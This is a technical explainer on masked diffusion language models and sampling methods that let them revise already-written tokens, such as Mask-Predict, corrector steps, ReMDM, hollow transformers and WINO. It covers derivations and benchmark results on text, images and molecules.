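# Revokable decoding: how generative models revise tokens they have already written

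## How masked generation works and why its tokens are final

Revokable decoding is any way of generating text, images or other sequences in which the generator can change a piece of its output after writing it. It comes up mainly with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, in no fixed order and often many at a time. In their standard form, these models never revise what they have filled in, so a word from the second pass stays even if the words from the tenth pass make it plainly wrong.

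Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary or, in image models, codes for small patches of a picture. Most large language models are autoregressive: they write tokens from left to right, running the network once for each token. A masked diffusion model works on the whole sequence at once. Some positions hold ordinary tokens and the rest hold a mask token. The network, called the denoiser, returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. To generate an answer, the model starts with a row of masks after the prompt. It then runs the denoiser, writes tokens into some of the masked positions (commits them), and repeats both steps on the fuller sequence until no mask remains. Generation time then depends on the number of passes and no longer on the length of the text. This is the main attraction, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in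 *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, and commercial systems of this kind write more than a thousand tokens a second on standard graphics processors.

Most experiments on revision use LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025).

Autoregressive models cannot revise their tokens either, but this limitation is more frustrating in masked diffusion. An autoregressive model chooses each token from the text to its left and never computes anything about that position again. A masked diffusion model recomputes the whole sequence at every pass, with context on both sides, so evidence that an early token was a mistake is often available to the network, but the sampling rule prevents the model from changing the token.

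### Masking a text and undoing it

Training requires examples of half-finished texts, and random masking supplies them. Take a text and a time t between 0 and 1. Each token stays visible with probability α_t and turns into a mask with probability 1 − α_t, independently of its neighbours. The share α_t falls from 1 at time 0 (everything visible) to 0 at time 1 (everything masked), and a token that has turned into a mask stays one at all later times. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, worked out the version that much later work builds on. The simplest schedule, and LLaDA's, is α_t = 1 − t. (Some papers use α for the masked share instead, which turns every formula below upside down.)

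Generation runs this process backwards, from time 1 to time 0. Suppose it stands at time t and moves to a slightly earlier time s. For a masked token, the backward step needs to know how likely it is that the token was still visible at s. Tokens masked by time t make up a share 1 − α_t of the total. Those that turned into masks between s and t make up α_s − α_t. So a masked token is revealed with probability

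(α_s − α_t) / (1 − α_t)

and stays masked otherwise. If half the tokens are visible and the step should bring the share to 60%, each remaining mask has a chance of 0.1 / 0.5, or one in five, of turning into a token. On the last step α_s is 1, the fraction is 1, and no mask survives.

By the same reasoning, a visible token has zero probability of changing. The forward process never turns a mask back into a token, so a token visible at time t was also visible at s, and it was the same token. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "failure to remask" property. It follows from using masks as the only kind of noise and was not a separate design choice.

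### Why the rule is right in training and wrong in use

The backward step above requires the original text, because each mask it reveals becomes the token that was there before. A generator has no original text, so Sahoo and colleagues use the denoiser's prediction instead. Each masked position is still revealed with the probability just given, but its token is drawn from the denoiser's distribution for that position.

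During training, every visible token comes from the original text, so it is correct and never needs to change. The sampler also leaves visible tokens unchanged during generation, even though they are then the model's own earlier samples and may be wrong.

The training loss has the same blind spot. For a text with L positions, Nie and colleagues minimise the average of

−(1/t) · Σ log p(original token at i | partly masked text),

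where the sum runs only over the masked positions i. What the network outputs at visible positions has no effect on the loss. Sahoo and colleagues go a step further with a device they call carry-over unmasking, which overwrites the network's output at every visible position with a copy of the input token. The copied token has probability 1, its logarithm is 0, and the position drops out of the loss. There was a good reason to do this, since it improved the model's likelihood on test text. But it means that no training example ever asks the denoiser to replace a wrong token, and none asks it to fill a mask that stands next to one. Kuleshov and colleagues make the same point from the side of the noise process: masking never turns a mask back into a token, so the reverse process contains no example of a revision to learn from.

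One can change the sampling rule without retraining the network, as Wang and colleagues do with a sampler that turns some committed tokens back into masks. It is harder to tell whether a network trained only on correct context then makes sensible predictions at the reopened positions.

### "She sell": errors from writing two words at once

A denoiser can be mistaken about a single word, but writing several tokens in one step (parallel decoding) adds another kind of error, which would occur even if every probability the network gave were perfect. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a text that could begin with either "She sells" or "They sell".

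Say the two phrases are equally likely. The denoiser returns a distribution for each position separately, so for the first it gives "She" and "They" half each, and for the second "sells" and "sell" half each. Both distributions are exactly right. If the sampler now draws both words in the same step, it draws them independently:

| Phrase | True probability | Probability when drawn in one step |
|---|---|---|
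| She sells | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| They sell | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| She sell | 0 | 1/4 |
| They sells | 0 | 1/4 |

Half the outputs are ungrammatical. If the sampler had drawn "She" first and run the denoiser again, the second distribution would have put all its probability on "sells". With irreversible decoding, the error can't be corrected, so every later pass fills in the rest of the sentence based on "She sell".

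This kind of error can occur even without random sampling. Suppose the possible phrases are "New York", with probability 0.4, and "Los Angeles" and "Los Alamos", with probability 0.3 each. The most likely first word is "Los" (0.6) and the most likely second word is "York" (0.4), so a sampler that fills both positions at once with the most likely token for each will always write "Los York".

The total correlation of the tokens committed together measures the loss exactly. It is the sum of the uncertainties of the individual positions minus the uncertainty of the whole group, in bits. For "She sells / They sell", it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that parallel decoding is exact when the tokens in a group are independent of each other given the text so far, and stress that they rarely are in ordinary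 language, code or reasoning.

*How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total correlation for groups of four adjacent positions in LLaDA and in Dream, another openly available model family. With text on both sides of the group, the base version of LLaDA lost 1.78 bits on average. When everything from the group to the end of the text was still masked, as it is when a model continues a prompt, the loss was 5.47 bits. Dream's base model had similar losses of 1.70 and 4.90 bits. The estimate assumes that the network's predictions fit together into one consistent distribution, which may not be true, and on prose and in the continuation setting it tends to be somewhat below the exact loss. Parallel decoding therefore loses the most early on, when there is little text to constrain the words, and irreversible decoding cannot revise those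 early words even though all later predictions depend on them.

### Threshold decoding and blocks

The obvious remedy is to write tokens together only when there is little doubt about any of them. One way is to commit the K positions with the highest top probability at each step, with K fixed in advance. *Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the number vary, using a rule called threshold decoding. This rule commits every masked position whose top probability exceeds a set value, and never revises a committed token. If no position exceeds that value, it commits the most confident one so that the process can't stall.

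This works on "She sells / They sell". Neither word's probability exceeds one half, so the sampler falls back to committing one of them and settles the other on the next pass. If two positions have top tokens with probability 0.9 each, the chance that both are right together is at least 0.8, whatever the dependency between them. Each further position lowers this bound by another 0.1, so with ten such positions it reaches zero. The rule is also overcautious at times, because the sampler could safely commit two uncertain positions together if they are unrelated. Asadov and colleagues point out that no rule based on one position at a time can distinguish such a pair from "She sells / They sell", because the separate distributions look the same.

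The threshold sets the trade-off between speed and risk. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.9, following the official implementation. Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, vary it from 0.5 to 0.9 to measure how accuracy changes with compute. Threshold decoding is the baseline that any revision method has to beat, since it already removes much of the error from writing tokens simultaneously. But it can't correct a confidently wrong token, such as one to which the denoiser assigned a probability of 0.95 based on little context and which didn't fit the text written afterward.

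Most systems also restrict where the model may write. They divide the answer into blocks, fill the first block over several passes, and move on to the second only when the first has no masks left. The number of positions in a block is the block length. A block length of one amounts to left-to-right generation, while a block as long as the answer lets the model fill positions in any order.

Blocks are used partly to counter a side effect of LLaDA's fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues padded short answers in the fine-tuning data with end-of-text tokens and trained the model to predict the padding too. As a result, the model produces far too many end-of-text tokens when the sampler commits the most confident predictions first. Working in blocks from left to right prevents the sampler from filling the end of the answer before it has finished the earlier blocks. Blocks made little difference for the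 base model, which had no such padding in its training. Blocks also let the answer grow to any length, and they let the system store the network's intermediate results for each finished block and reuse them.

In Kuleshov and colleagues' survey, typical block lengths are 32 tokens for LLaDA, 16 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, and 256 for Google's Gemma Diffusion, which trains on random tokens instead of masks. Block length matters a lot for judging revision. Frković and colleagues treat 32 as the standard for LLaDA-style models and note that confidence-based decoding gets worse as blocks get longer. In *Wide-In, Narrow-Out*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) blame irreversibility for the poor quality of fast decoding, but they ran their main tests at a block length of 128.

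### What LLaDA calls remasking

The literature has a naming trap. LLaDA's standard sampler goes by "low-confidence remasking", which sounds as if it reopened doubtful tokens. It doesn't.

At each step, LLaDA's sampler predicts a token for every masked position at once, keeps some of these predictions, and turns the rest back into masks. To choose which to keep, it gives each new prediction a confidence equal to its probability and each already committed token a confidence of 1, then masks the positions with the lowest scores. Suppose three positions are still masked, their top predictions have probabilities 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4, and the schedule allows one new token. The sampler keeps the first prediction, discards the other two, and masks their positions again. A token committed in an earlier step always scores 1, so it is never masked again, however badly it now fits. *MDPO* (2025) identifies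 this as a limitation of both LLaDA's random and confidence-based strategies, because they score only predictions for positions that were masked when the step began.

"Low-confidence remasking" withholds fresh predictions, and other papers call the same procedure high-confidence unmasking. Nie and colleagues took the idea from MaskGIT, a 2022 image generator that Wang and colleagues also count among the models that cannot remask. Remasking in the proper sense means turning a committed token back into a mask so that the denoiser predicts that position again.

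### How to ask whether a written token fits

To revise tokens, a model first has to find the doubtful ones. The natural test is to hide one token, leave the rest of the sequence visible, and check the probability the denoiser gives the hidden token. This is the token's leave-one-out probability, written p(x_i | x_−i) for token x_i at position i, where x_−i is the sequence without that position. *Informed Correctors for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) observes that a masked diffusion model can already compute this probability. A mask carries no information about the token it hides, so running the denoiser with a mask at position i is equivalent to conditioning on all the other positions.

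In the running example, "She sell", a perfect denoiser assigns all probability to "sells" when "sell" is masked, so "sell" scores zero. When "She" is masked instead, the denoiser assigns all probability to "They", so "She" also scores zero. The test detects the clash but can't attribute it to one word, because neither is wrong on its own and changing either one fixes the phrase. Masking both again and sampling them simultaneously would bring back the agreement error half the time.

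Checking tokens this way takes a lot of computation because each position has to be masked in a separate run of the network. A 256-token answer needs 256 runs, as many as writing it one token at a time.

An ordinary pass also returns a distribution at each visible position, but the probability it gives the visible token is a poor substitute for a separate run on that token. The network has the token in its input and can copy it, so a high probability may mean only that the token is present. The loss also never covered this output, so nothing in training made it a sensible judgement. With carry-over unmasking, the probability is 1 by definition, for right and wrong tokens alike. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) defines the property an ordinary network lacks: the prediction at a position must depend on the input only through the other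 positions, so that it is the same whether the token there is masked or visible. Much of the work on revision tries to get that property, or something near it, without a separate run per token.

### Counting compute and judging text

Compute is usually measured in forward passes, or runs of the network, which papers often report as the number of function evaluations (NFE). NFE works reasonably well for comparing two ways of sampling from the same model, but it is a bad measure for comparing model families, because a LLaDA pass recomputes the entire sequence while an autoregressive model can reuse stored results for tokens it has already written. Some revision methods also require more computation per pass, so careful papers report running time as well.

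When a task has a right answer, such as a mathematics problem, quality is the share of correct answers. Free text is harder to score. Generative perplexity measures how surprising the generated text is to a separate language model, with lower values for more predictable text. But bad text can also score low. Wang and colleagues got a score of 1.5 from a text that repeated the word "love" over and over, while real web text scores 14.8. They therefore rely mainly on MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones and gives a value between 0 and 1 for how closely they match in quality and variety.

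Their measurements of the standard sampler give an idea of how much final tokens reduce text quality. They generated 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens per setting from the model of Sahoo and colleagues. The MAUVE score was 0.042 with 1,024 steps, 0.037 with 2,048 and 0.035 with 4,096, while an autoregressive model of the same architecture reached 0.760. The additional steps did almost nothing, because at most 1,024 steps can reveal a token and the rest leave the sequence unchanged.

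The same figures suggest that "She sell" errors are only part of the problem. If the reveals are spread evenly over the steps, about 63% of tokens share their step with at least one other token at 1,024 steps, but only about 22% do at 4,096. The score did not rise even though simultaneous writing became much rarer. The poor text is more likely because the denoiser also draws wrong tokens one at a time, and each wrong token stays in the context for every later draw.

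## Remasking at random or by recorded confidence

A sampler has to decide which tokens to remask. The leave-one-out test would take a forward pass for each token, so the early methods use rules that need less compute. Some remask tokens at random. Others record the probability each token had when the sampler wrote it, and remask the tokens with the lowest recorded probabilities.

### Mask-Predict and MaskGIT

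Reopening by recorded probability comes from machine translation. Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Mask-Predict*, trained a network to fill in the masked words of a translation, given the sentence in the source language. To translate, their system first predicts the number of tokens, N. It fills all N positions in one pass with the most probable token for each, and records those probabilities. After this opening pass (round 0), in each round t of T it masks the

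n = N · (T − t) / T

tokens with the lowest recorded probabilities and predicts them again. With T = 10, it masks 90% of the tokens in round 1, 80% in round 2 and 10% in round 9. A token that stays visible keeps its old probability on record, although the text around it has changed.

In one of the paper's examples, the system translates a German sentence about French troops in three passes. The first gives "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November." The doubled word is the same kind of error as "She sell", because "completed" was a likely word at two positions and the system predicted each independently. The system keeps "The", "20", "November" and the full stop, masks the other eight tokens, and gets "The departure of French combat troops was completed on 20 November." It then masks the four tokens with the lowest recorded confidence and ends with "The withdrawal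 of French combat troops was completed on November 20th." Two of those four had been written in the first pass and kept in the second, so this is revision in the proper sense.

The extra passes raised the English-to-German BLEU score (which measures overlap with human translations, out of 100) from 18.05 after one pass to 25.94 after four and 27.03 after ten. A left-to-right model of the same size scored 27.74. The share of repeated words fell from 16.7% after one pass to 1.1% after four. The multi-pass model's BLEU scores depend on training with translations from a left-to-right model. When Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained on the original human translations instead, the ten-pass score fell to 24.61.

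The scores above don't show whether predicting in rounds or reopening old tokens helped. *Inference Strategies for Machine Translation with Conditional Masking* (Kreutzer, Foster and Cherry, 2020) compared the published algorithm with a variant that can never remask a token once it has been kept after a round, and found no significant difference between the two with ten rounds. The gain in translation therefore seems to come from committing tokens gradually. Translation may also be an easy case for irreversible decoding, because the source sentence already determines most of the output's content.

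Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MaskGIT*, applied the method to images but stopped remasking committed tokens, a rule that LLaDA later adopted. Their sampler writes the 256 tokens of an image in eight passes, committing few tokens in the early passes and many in the late ones. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a closer match, was best at 8 to 12 passes and got worse with more. Chang and colleagues suspect that with many passes, the sampler keeps only its safest predictions and loses variety. *Plug-and-Play Context Feature Reuse for Efficient Masked Generation* (2025) attributes the same effect to the sampling schedule, and reports steady improvement from 12 to 32 passes with a revised schedule.

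### Corrector steps

Random reopening grew out of work on noise processes. Campbell, Benton and colleagues (2022), in *A Continuous Time Framework for Discrete Denoising Models*, describe noise as something that happens continuously. At every moment there is a rate at which the forward process damages tokens, and a matching rate at which the reverse process repairs them. An ordinary sampling step follows the reverse rate and moves the sequence to an earlier, cleaner time. They call this the predictor, and add corrector steps that apply the forward and reverse rates together:

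corrector rate = forward rate + reverse rate.

Under this combined rate, damage and repair balance. A set of sequences that already has the right distribution for time t keeps it, and a set that has drifted from it through earlier errors moves back towards it. If the noise consists of masks, a corrector step masks some visible tokens and fills in some masked ones, while the expected number of masks stays the same.

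Campbell and colleagues tested the idea on small photographs, with noise that shifts pixel values instead of masking them. Adding ten corrector steps after each predictor step during the last tenth of the process lowered FID from 8.10 to 3.74. Both samplers used 1,000 forward passes, so extra compute does not explain the gain. With fewer total passes, fewer corrector steps worked better, because each pass used for correction leaves one fewer for the predictor, which must then take larger steps. On melodies, two corrector steps per predictor step barely reduced the distance between the note frequencies of generated and real music, from 0.3765 to 0.3762.

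### The ReMDM sampler

Wang and colleagues' ReMDM ("remasking diffusion model") turns random remasking into a general rule for masked diffusion models. It adds one quantity to the standard sampler, the probability σ_t that each visible token goes back to a mask in the step from time t to the earlier time s.

If some tokens disappear, the sampler has to reveal more masks to stay on schedule. Before the step, a share α_t of the positions is visible. After the remasking, (1 − σ_t)α_t of them still are. The schedule calls for α_s, so the difference must come from the masked positions, which make up 1 − α_t of the total. Each of these therefore needs a reveal probability of

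(α_s − (1 − σ_t)α_t) / (1 − α_t).

With σ_t = 0, this is the standard formula again. Take the step used earlier, from half the tokens visible to 60%, and apply it to 1,000 positions:

| | No remasking (σ_t = 0) | Remasking (σ_t = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible before the step | 500 | 500 |
| Tokens turned back into masks | 0 | 50 |
| Reveal probability for each mask | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Masks revealed | 100 | 150 |
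| Visible after the step | 600 | 600 |

If this step remasks a token, its position stays masked until at least the next step, when the denoiser predicts the token there without being able to copy the old one.

The reveal probability can't exceed 1, which puts a ceiling on σ_t. Setting the formula to at most 1 and solving gives

σ_t ≤ (1 − α_s) / α_t,

and σ_t is itself a probability, so it can't exceed 1 either. In the example the ceiling is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. At that value the sampler keeps only 100 of its 500 tokens and reveals all 500 masks, which again leaves 600 visible. During the first half of the process the ceiling is 1. After that it falls, and on the last step, where α_s = 1, it reaches 0, because no later pass could refill a reopened position.

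### Why a pretrained network still works

The denoiser is trained on texts in which each token is visible with probability α_t. ReMDM starts at time 1 with every token masked, as the standard sampler does. If each token is visible with probability α_t at one step, the formula above makes it visible with probability α_s at the next, and so on down to time 0. If every revealed token is also the original one, the partly masked texts at each time have exactly the same distribution as in training, even though some tokens have been revealed and then remasked. Wang and colleagues can therefore run ReMDM on existing networks without retraining them.

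The assumption fails during generation, when the network's guesses replace the original tokens. In *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026) object that the guarantee assumes a perfect denoiser, the only case where single tokens would not need correcting.

ReMDM also has to drop the assumption that makes tokens final, which is that the forward process never turns a mask back into a token. ReMDM's forward process does this with probability σ_tα_t / (1 − α_s), or 0.125 in the example. It restores the token from the original text, so its next state depends on that text as well as on the current state. This makes no practical difference, because training only uses the state at a single time.

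One could still train a network with σ_t above zero. The loss would still have one term for each masked position, and only the weights of the terms would change. Wang and colleagues tried this on a set of small molecules. Perplexity on held-out molecules was 2.094 with the ordinary loss and 2.107 and 2.119 with two versions of the remasking loss, so retraining brought no improvement.

### Choosing how much to reopen

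Every σ_t between zero and the ceiling keeps the schedule intact, so the derivation leaves open how many tokens to reopen. Wang and colleagues try these rules, where η is a constant they set by experiment:

| Schedule | Rule |
|---|---|
| Capped | σ_t = η, or the ceiling if that is lower |
| Rescaled | σ_t = η × the ceiling |
| Confidence-based | multiplies σ_t by a weight for each token, higher for tokens with a low recorded probability |
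| Switch | no remasking until a chosen time, then one of the rules above |
| Loop | fills most of the text, holds the visible share constant while it remasks and refills, then fills the rest |

The capped and rescaled schedules differ mainly late in the process. When 90% of the text is visible, the ceiling is about 0.11. With η = 0.02, the capped schedule still reopens 2% of the visible tokens at each step, but the rescaled one reopens only about 0.2%.

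The loop is meant to concentrate compute where the denoiser has the most context. In the main text experiments, it holds the visible share of tokens at 0.9 with σ_t = 0.02. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each pass remasks about 18 of the 922 visible tokens and fills about 18 of the 102 masks. The denoiser predicts each remasked token with nine tenths of the text visible, whereas it wrote many of the original tokens with hardly any text visible. If the sampler remasks a good token by chance, the denoiser will probably restore it or choose another suitable one.

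Earlier corrector samplers fit the same formula. Campbell and colleagues' method, applied to masks, is the forward-backward corrector, and it amounts to ReMDM with

σ_t = (α_s − α_t) / α_t.

In the example this is 0.2, so the sampler reopens 100 tokens, reveals 200 and ends with 600 visible. It always reopens as many tokens as the step gains overall, so it reveals twice as many as the standard sampler. The corrector from discrete flow matching, a related family of generators, multiplies the same expression by an adjustable factor β_t.

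In both correctors, the number of tokens reopened in a step depends on how far the schedule advances, so a run with more steps reopens fewer tokens in each one. Over a whole run, forward-backward reopens each position about once on average, whether the run has a hundred steps or several thousand. With the β_t that Wang and colleagues use, discrete flow matching reopens each position about six times. The loop reopens a fixed share at every step, so its total grows with the number of steps, from roughly 9 times per position over 1,024 steps to 37 over 4,096. Neither corrector can run a loop, because a loop holds the visible share constant, which makes α_s − α_t zero and stops the remasking.

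### What a recorded probability misses

The confidence-based schedule gives each visible token a weight proportional to exp(−p), where p is the probability the token had when the sampler last wrote it, and normalizes the weights to sum to 1. The preference for remasking less confident tokens is mild. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the least confident token is at most 2.7 times as likely to be remasked as the most confident one. Because the weights sum to 1, the schedule remasks at most one token per step on average, even when σ_t is near its maximum.

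A more serious limitation, which the schedule shares with Mask-Predict, is that the recorded probabilities go out of date. A token that had a probability of 0.95 when most of the text was blank keeps that value even if the finished text makes it absurd. Ghazvininejad and colleagues tried updating the old values or letting them decay, but kept the simple version because it worked well. In its favour, they note that early tokens tend to have low recorded probabilities, since the network had little context when it predicted them. The sampler therefore tends to revise tokens from the early steps, as it should, but it may not pick the ones that are wrong.

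On hard reasoning problems, the mistakes that matter may be in high-confidence tokens. *Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* (2026) examines school mathematics questions that LLaDA had failed to solve in 100 attempts with threshold decoding. In 32 new attempts at each question with LLaDA's standard sampler, the same wrong answer came up at least 24 times for 45% of the questions and all 32 times for 15%. The paper attributes this to "false confidence", in which tokens fit the surrounding text but belong to a wrong line of reasoning. A sampler that reopens the least confident tokens would leave these in place. The evidence is indirect, because the questions were chosen from the model's failures and the model may misunderstand some of them, in which case no choice of tokens to reopen would help.

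### Results on web text

The largest gains from ReMDM are in free text. Wang and colleagues used the 169-million-parameter model of Sahoo and colleagues, which had learned from the web pages of the OpenWebText collection, and changed only the sampler. All samplers drew from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, a common device called nucleus sampling. The MAUVE scores for texts of 1,024 tokens were:

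| Sampler | 128 steps | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no remasking | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Forward-backward | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.197 | 0.243 |
| Discrete flow matching | 0.041 | 0.144 | 0.211 | 0.254 | 0.294 | 0.269 |
| ReMDM | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.610 | 0.656 |

With 1,024 passes, ReMDM closes about half the gap between the standard sampler's score and the left-to-right model's 0.760. With 4,096, it closes most of the gap. Unlike the standard sampler, ReMDM can use every extra step to replace tokens. At 128 steps, forward-backward scores slightly higher than ReMDM.

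These are good results for so simple a change, but some of ReMDM's lead may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues picked its schedule and constant by comparing MAUVE scores, choosing the capped schedule for short runs and the loop schedule for long ones. The forward-backward corrector has no constant to tune, and they took the schedule for discrete flow matching from that method's original paper.

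More reopening is also not always better. Without the loop, the capped schedule's score rose from 0.355 at 1,024 steps to 0.474 at 2,048, then fell to 0.353 at 4,096. By then it had reopened each position about 16 times, compared with 37 for the loop, so the number of reopenings alone can't explain the drop. The loop reopens tokens only once most of the text is written, while the capped schedule starts as soon as it has written anything.

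MAUVE is also a weak measure of whether a text makes sense. Wang and colleagues print a sample from the 4,096-step sampler, a sports car review that stays on its subject in mostly fluent English, unlike the standard sampler's text. But the review gives the car a 3.0-litre engine and, two sentences later, a 2-litre one, a contradiction that remained even though the sampler reopened tokens many times.

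### How remasking can game generative perplexity

Raising the remasking probability lowers generative perplexity almost without limit. Wang and colleagues show this with the capped schedule at 1,024 steps. The last column is the entropy of the tokens within each text, which measures variety and would be zero if the text repeated a single token.

| | MAUVE | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
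| Cap of 0.008 | 0.36 | 27.7 | 5.32 |
| Cap of 0.05 | 0.25 | 12.9 | 4.93 |
| Cap of 0.2 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 2.43 |
| Real web text | 1.00 | 14.8 | 5.44 |

Text generated with a cap of 0.05 already has lower perplexity than human text, but its MAUVE score is worse than with the smaller cap. The sample mentioned earlier, with a perplexity of 1.5, came from the cap of 0.2. It opens by repeating "my love" a few times and then consists almost entirely of the word "hate".

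This repetition lowers perplexity because, after twenty repetitions of a word, the twenty-first is nearly certain. Remasking probably causes it by replacing each reopened token with a draw from the tokens the denoiser rates likely in context, with nucleus sampling excluding the unlikely ones. An unusual word has to be drawn again each time its position is reopened, while a common word can return at any draw. Once a word has appeared several times, it becomes even more likely to be drawn at the next reopened position.

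Heavy remasking can greatly lower perplexity while making the text worse. The main ReMDM results don't have this problem. At 4,096 steps, the texts have an entropy of 5.20, close to the left-to-right model's 5.22.

### Images, molecules and LLaDA

For images, Wang and colleagues took the trained MaskGIT network and compared three samplers on 50,000 images each. The figures are FID scores, so lower is better:

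| Sampler | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | 6.74 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Standard masked diffusion | 7.88 | 5.37 | 4.69 |
| ReMDM | 7.40 | 4.92 | 4.45 |

With 16 steps, committing the most confident predictions, as MaskGIT does, improves results more than being able to revise tokens, but with 64 steps ReMDM does better. Chang and colleagues had reported an FID of 6.18 for MaskGIT after only eight passes with their own schedule, so there is little reason to remask when speed matters.

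The gain is also small next to the effect of temperature, a setting that makes the sampler favour likely tokens more strongly when it is below 1. The table reports each sampler at the temperature chosen for it, which is 0.8 for both ReMDM and the standard sampler. At that temperature and 64 steps, remasking improves FID from 4.69 to 4.45. The same remasking schedule worsens FID from 13.96 to 16.69 at a temperature of 1.0, and from 8.43 to 9.65 at 0.6. This is probably because each reopening at a high temperature is another chance to draw a bad token, while at a low temperature it removes variety that was already scarce. The confidence-based schedule instead improves FID to 8.88 at 1.0 and worsens it to 5.35 at 0.8.

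Wang and colleagues tested ReMDM on molecule design, where the aim is to generate new molecules with a chosen property. They used models trained on about 133,000 small molecules, written as strings of up to 32 tokens, and steered them towards molecules with many rings. Stronger steering gives more rings but fewer valid, novel molecules. ReMDM achieved a better trade-off than the left-to-right model, the standard masked model and a model trained with random-token noise. Its advantage over the standard masked model was smaller when they steered towards drug-likeness.

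The best setting for molecules was a rescaled schedule with η = 0.9 and confidence weights, compared with η = 0.02 for web text. Because the weights keep the expected number of reopened tokens below one per step, the two settings are less different than they look. ReMDM's results against the other correctors were mixed under the mildest steering. At 32 steps, discrete flow matching produced 341 novel molecules and ReMDM produced 273, with slightly fewer rings on average in the discrete flow matching molecules. At 128 steps, ReMDM produced 348 and discrete flow matching produced 236, with about the same number of rings.

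The test closest to current language models uses LLaDA 8B and shows much smaller gains. LLaDA chooses positions by confidence, so Wang and colleagues adapted the loop to do the same, which makes it closer to Mask-Predict than to random remasking. The ordinary sampler first writes 28 of an answer's 32 tokens. For the next 32 steps, the sampler remasks the tokens with the lowest recorded probabilities (one per step on one task, four on the other) and fills the same number of masks. The ordinary sampler then completes the answer.

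On Countdown, where the model must combine three numbers arithmetically to reach a fourth, the success rate rose from 45.2% to 46.1%, each with a margin of error of 0.2 points. The discrete flow corrector scored 44.8%, below LLaDA without revision. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the score rose from 27.1 to 29.5. This score is the word overlap with correct answers minus the overlap with plausible wrong ones.

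Both gains are larger than the spread between repeated runs. But the ordinary sampler can use at most 32 passes to write an answer, and the loop adds 32 more, so the loop used more compute. All the samplers also drew tokens at random so that the runs would differ, whereas LLaDA normally takes the most probable token. Random draws produce more mistakes, so reopening tokens could help less in normal use.

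## Checking a written token against the rest of the text

Unlike a recorded probability, the leave-one-out probability never goes out of date, but computing it directly takes one forward pass per token. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to compute or approximate it for many tokens in a single pass.

### A network that cannot copy its input

*Informed Correctors for Discrete Diffusion Models* changes the network itself. Denoisers are usually transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to share information between positions. Position A attends to position B if the network uses what it has stored for B to compute its output for A. In an ordinary denoiser every position also attends to itself, so the network can copy a visible token.

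The paper's "hollow" transformer has two separate streams of computation, one carrying information only from left to right and the other only from right to left. The output for position i combines the left-to-right stream up to position i − 1 with the right-to-left stream from position i + 1 onwards. Token i therefore does not affect the output at its own position, so a single pass gives the leave-one-out probability of every token.

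This design also lets the network learn from visible tokens, which the usual loss skips. A hollow network can't copy a visible token, so it has to predict it from the rest of the text. The training loss averages the usual sum over masked positions with an equivalent sum over visible ones, which makes training converge faster.

During generation, a corrector step follows each ordinary step. The corrector scores every visible token by its margin, which is the token's log-probability minus that of the best alternative. It then picks k tokens at random, favoring those with low margins, and redraws each from its leave-one-out distribution. Masked positions stay masked. Because the corrector redraws all k tokens at once, a large k brings back "She sell" errors. Image quality got worse at k = 32 and above.

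A small artificial test isolates these errors. The sequences have 128 symbols from an alphabet of four, and each symbol either repeats the previous one or is the next one in a fixed cycle. Any other transition is an error. The samplers used exact probabilities, so errors could only come from writing several symbols in one step. The informed corrector made the fewest errors at every level of compute. The forward-backward corrector, which remasks at random, made more errors than a sampler with no corrector, which could use those passes to take smaller steps.

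The results on ImageNet pictures, with about 230 million parameters per model and 17 passes per image, were less clear-cut (lower FID is better):

| Network and sampler | FID |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no corrector | 6.28 |
| Ordinary network, forward-backward corrector | 7.41 |
| Ordinary network, ReMDM | 6.51 |
| Hollow network, no corrector | 10.24 |
| Hollow network, informed corrector | 6.26 |
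| Ordinary network, with a hollow network as corrector | 5.78 |

The hollow network is a much worse denoiser, probably because its two streams meet only near the output, which leaves little room to combine left and right context. When one network does both jobs, the corrector only makes up for this loss. The best result needs two networks with 400 million parameters in total. The method also requires training a hollow network, so it doesn't work with an existing model such as LLaDA on its own.

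### WINO: writing and checking in one pass

Hong and colleagues leave the network alone and change its input. Their method, WINO (for "wide-in, narrow-out"), writes tokens generously and then applies a stricter test to decide which ones stay. Each step works as follows:

1. The sampler appends a "shadow block" to the sequence, with one mask for each position in the current block. Each shadow mask has the same position number as the token it checks, so the network makes a prediction for that place in the text.
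2. The ordinary positions do not attend to the shadow block, so their predictions stay the same as without it. Each shadow mask attends to everything except the token it checks.
3. The network runs once. Wherever a masked position in the current block has a top token with a probability above the draft threshold, the sampler writes that token.
4. For each token from earlier steps, the sampler looks up the probability that the shadow output gives it. If this is below the verification threshold, the sampler remasks the token.

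The sampler repeats these steps until the block has no masks left, then moves to the next block. Hong and colleagues set the verification threshold to 0.9 and choose a draft threshold between 0.5 and 0.7.

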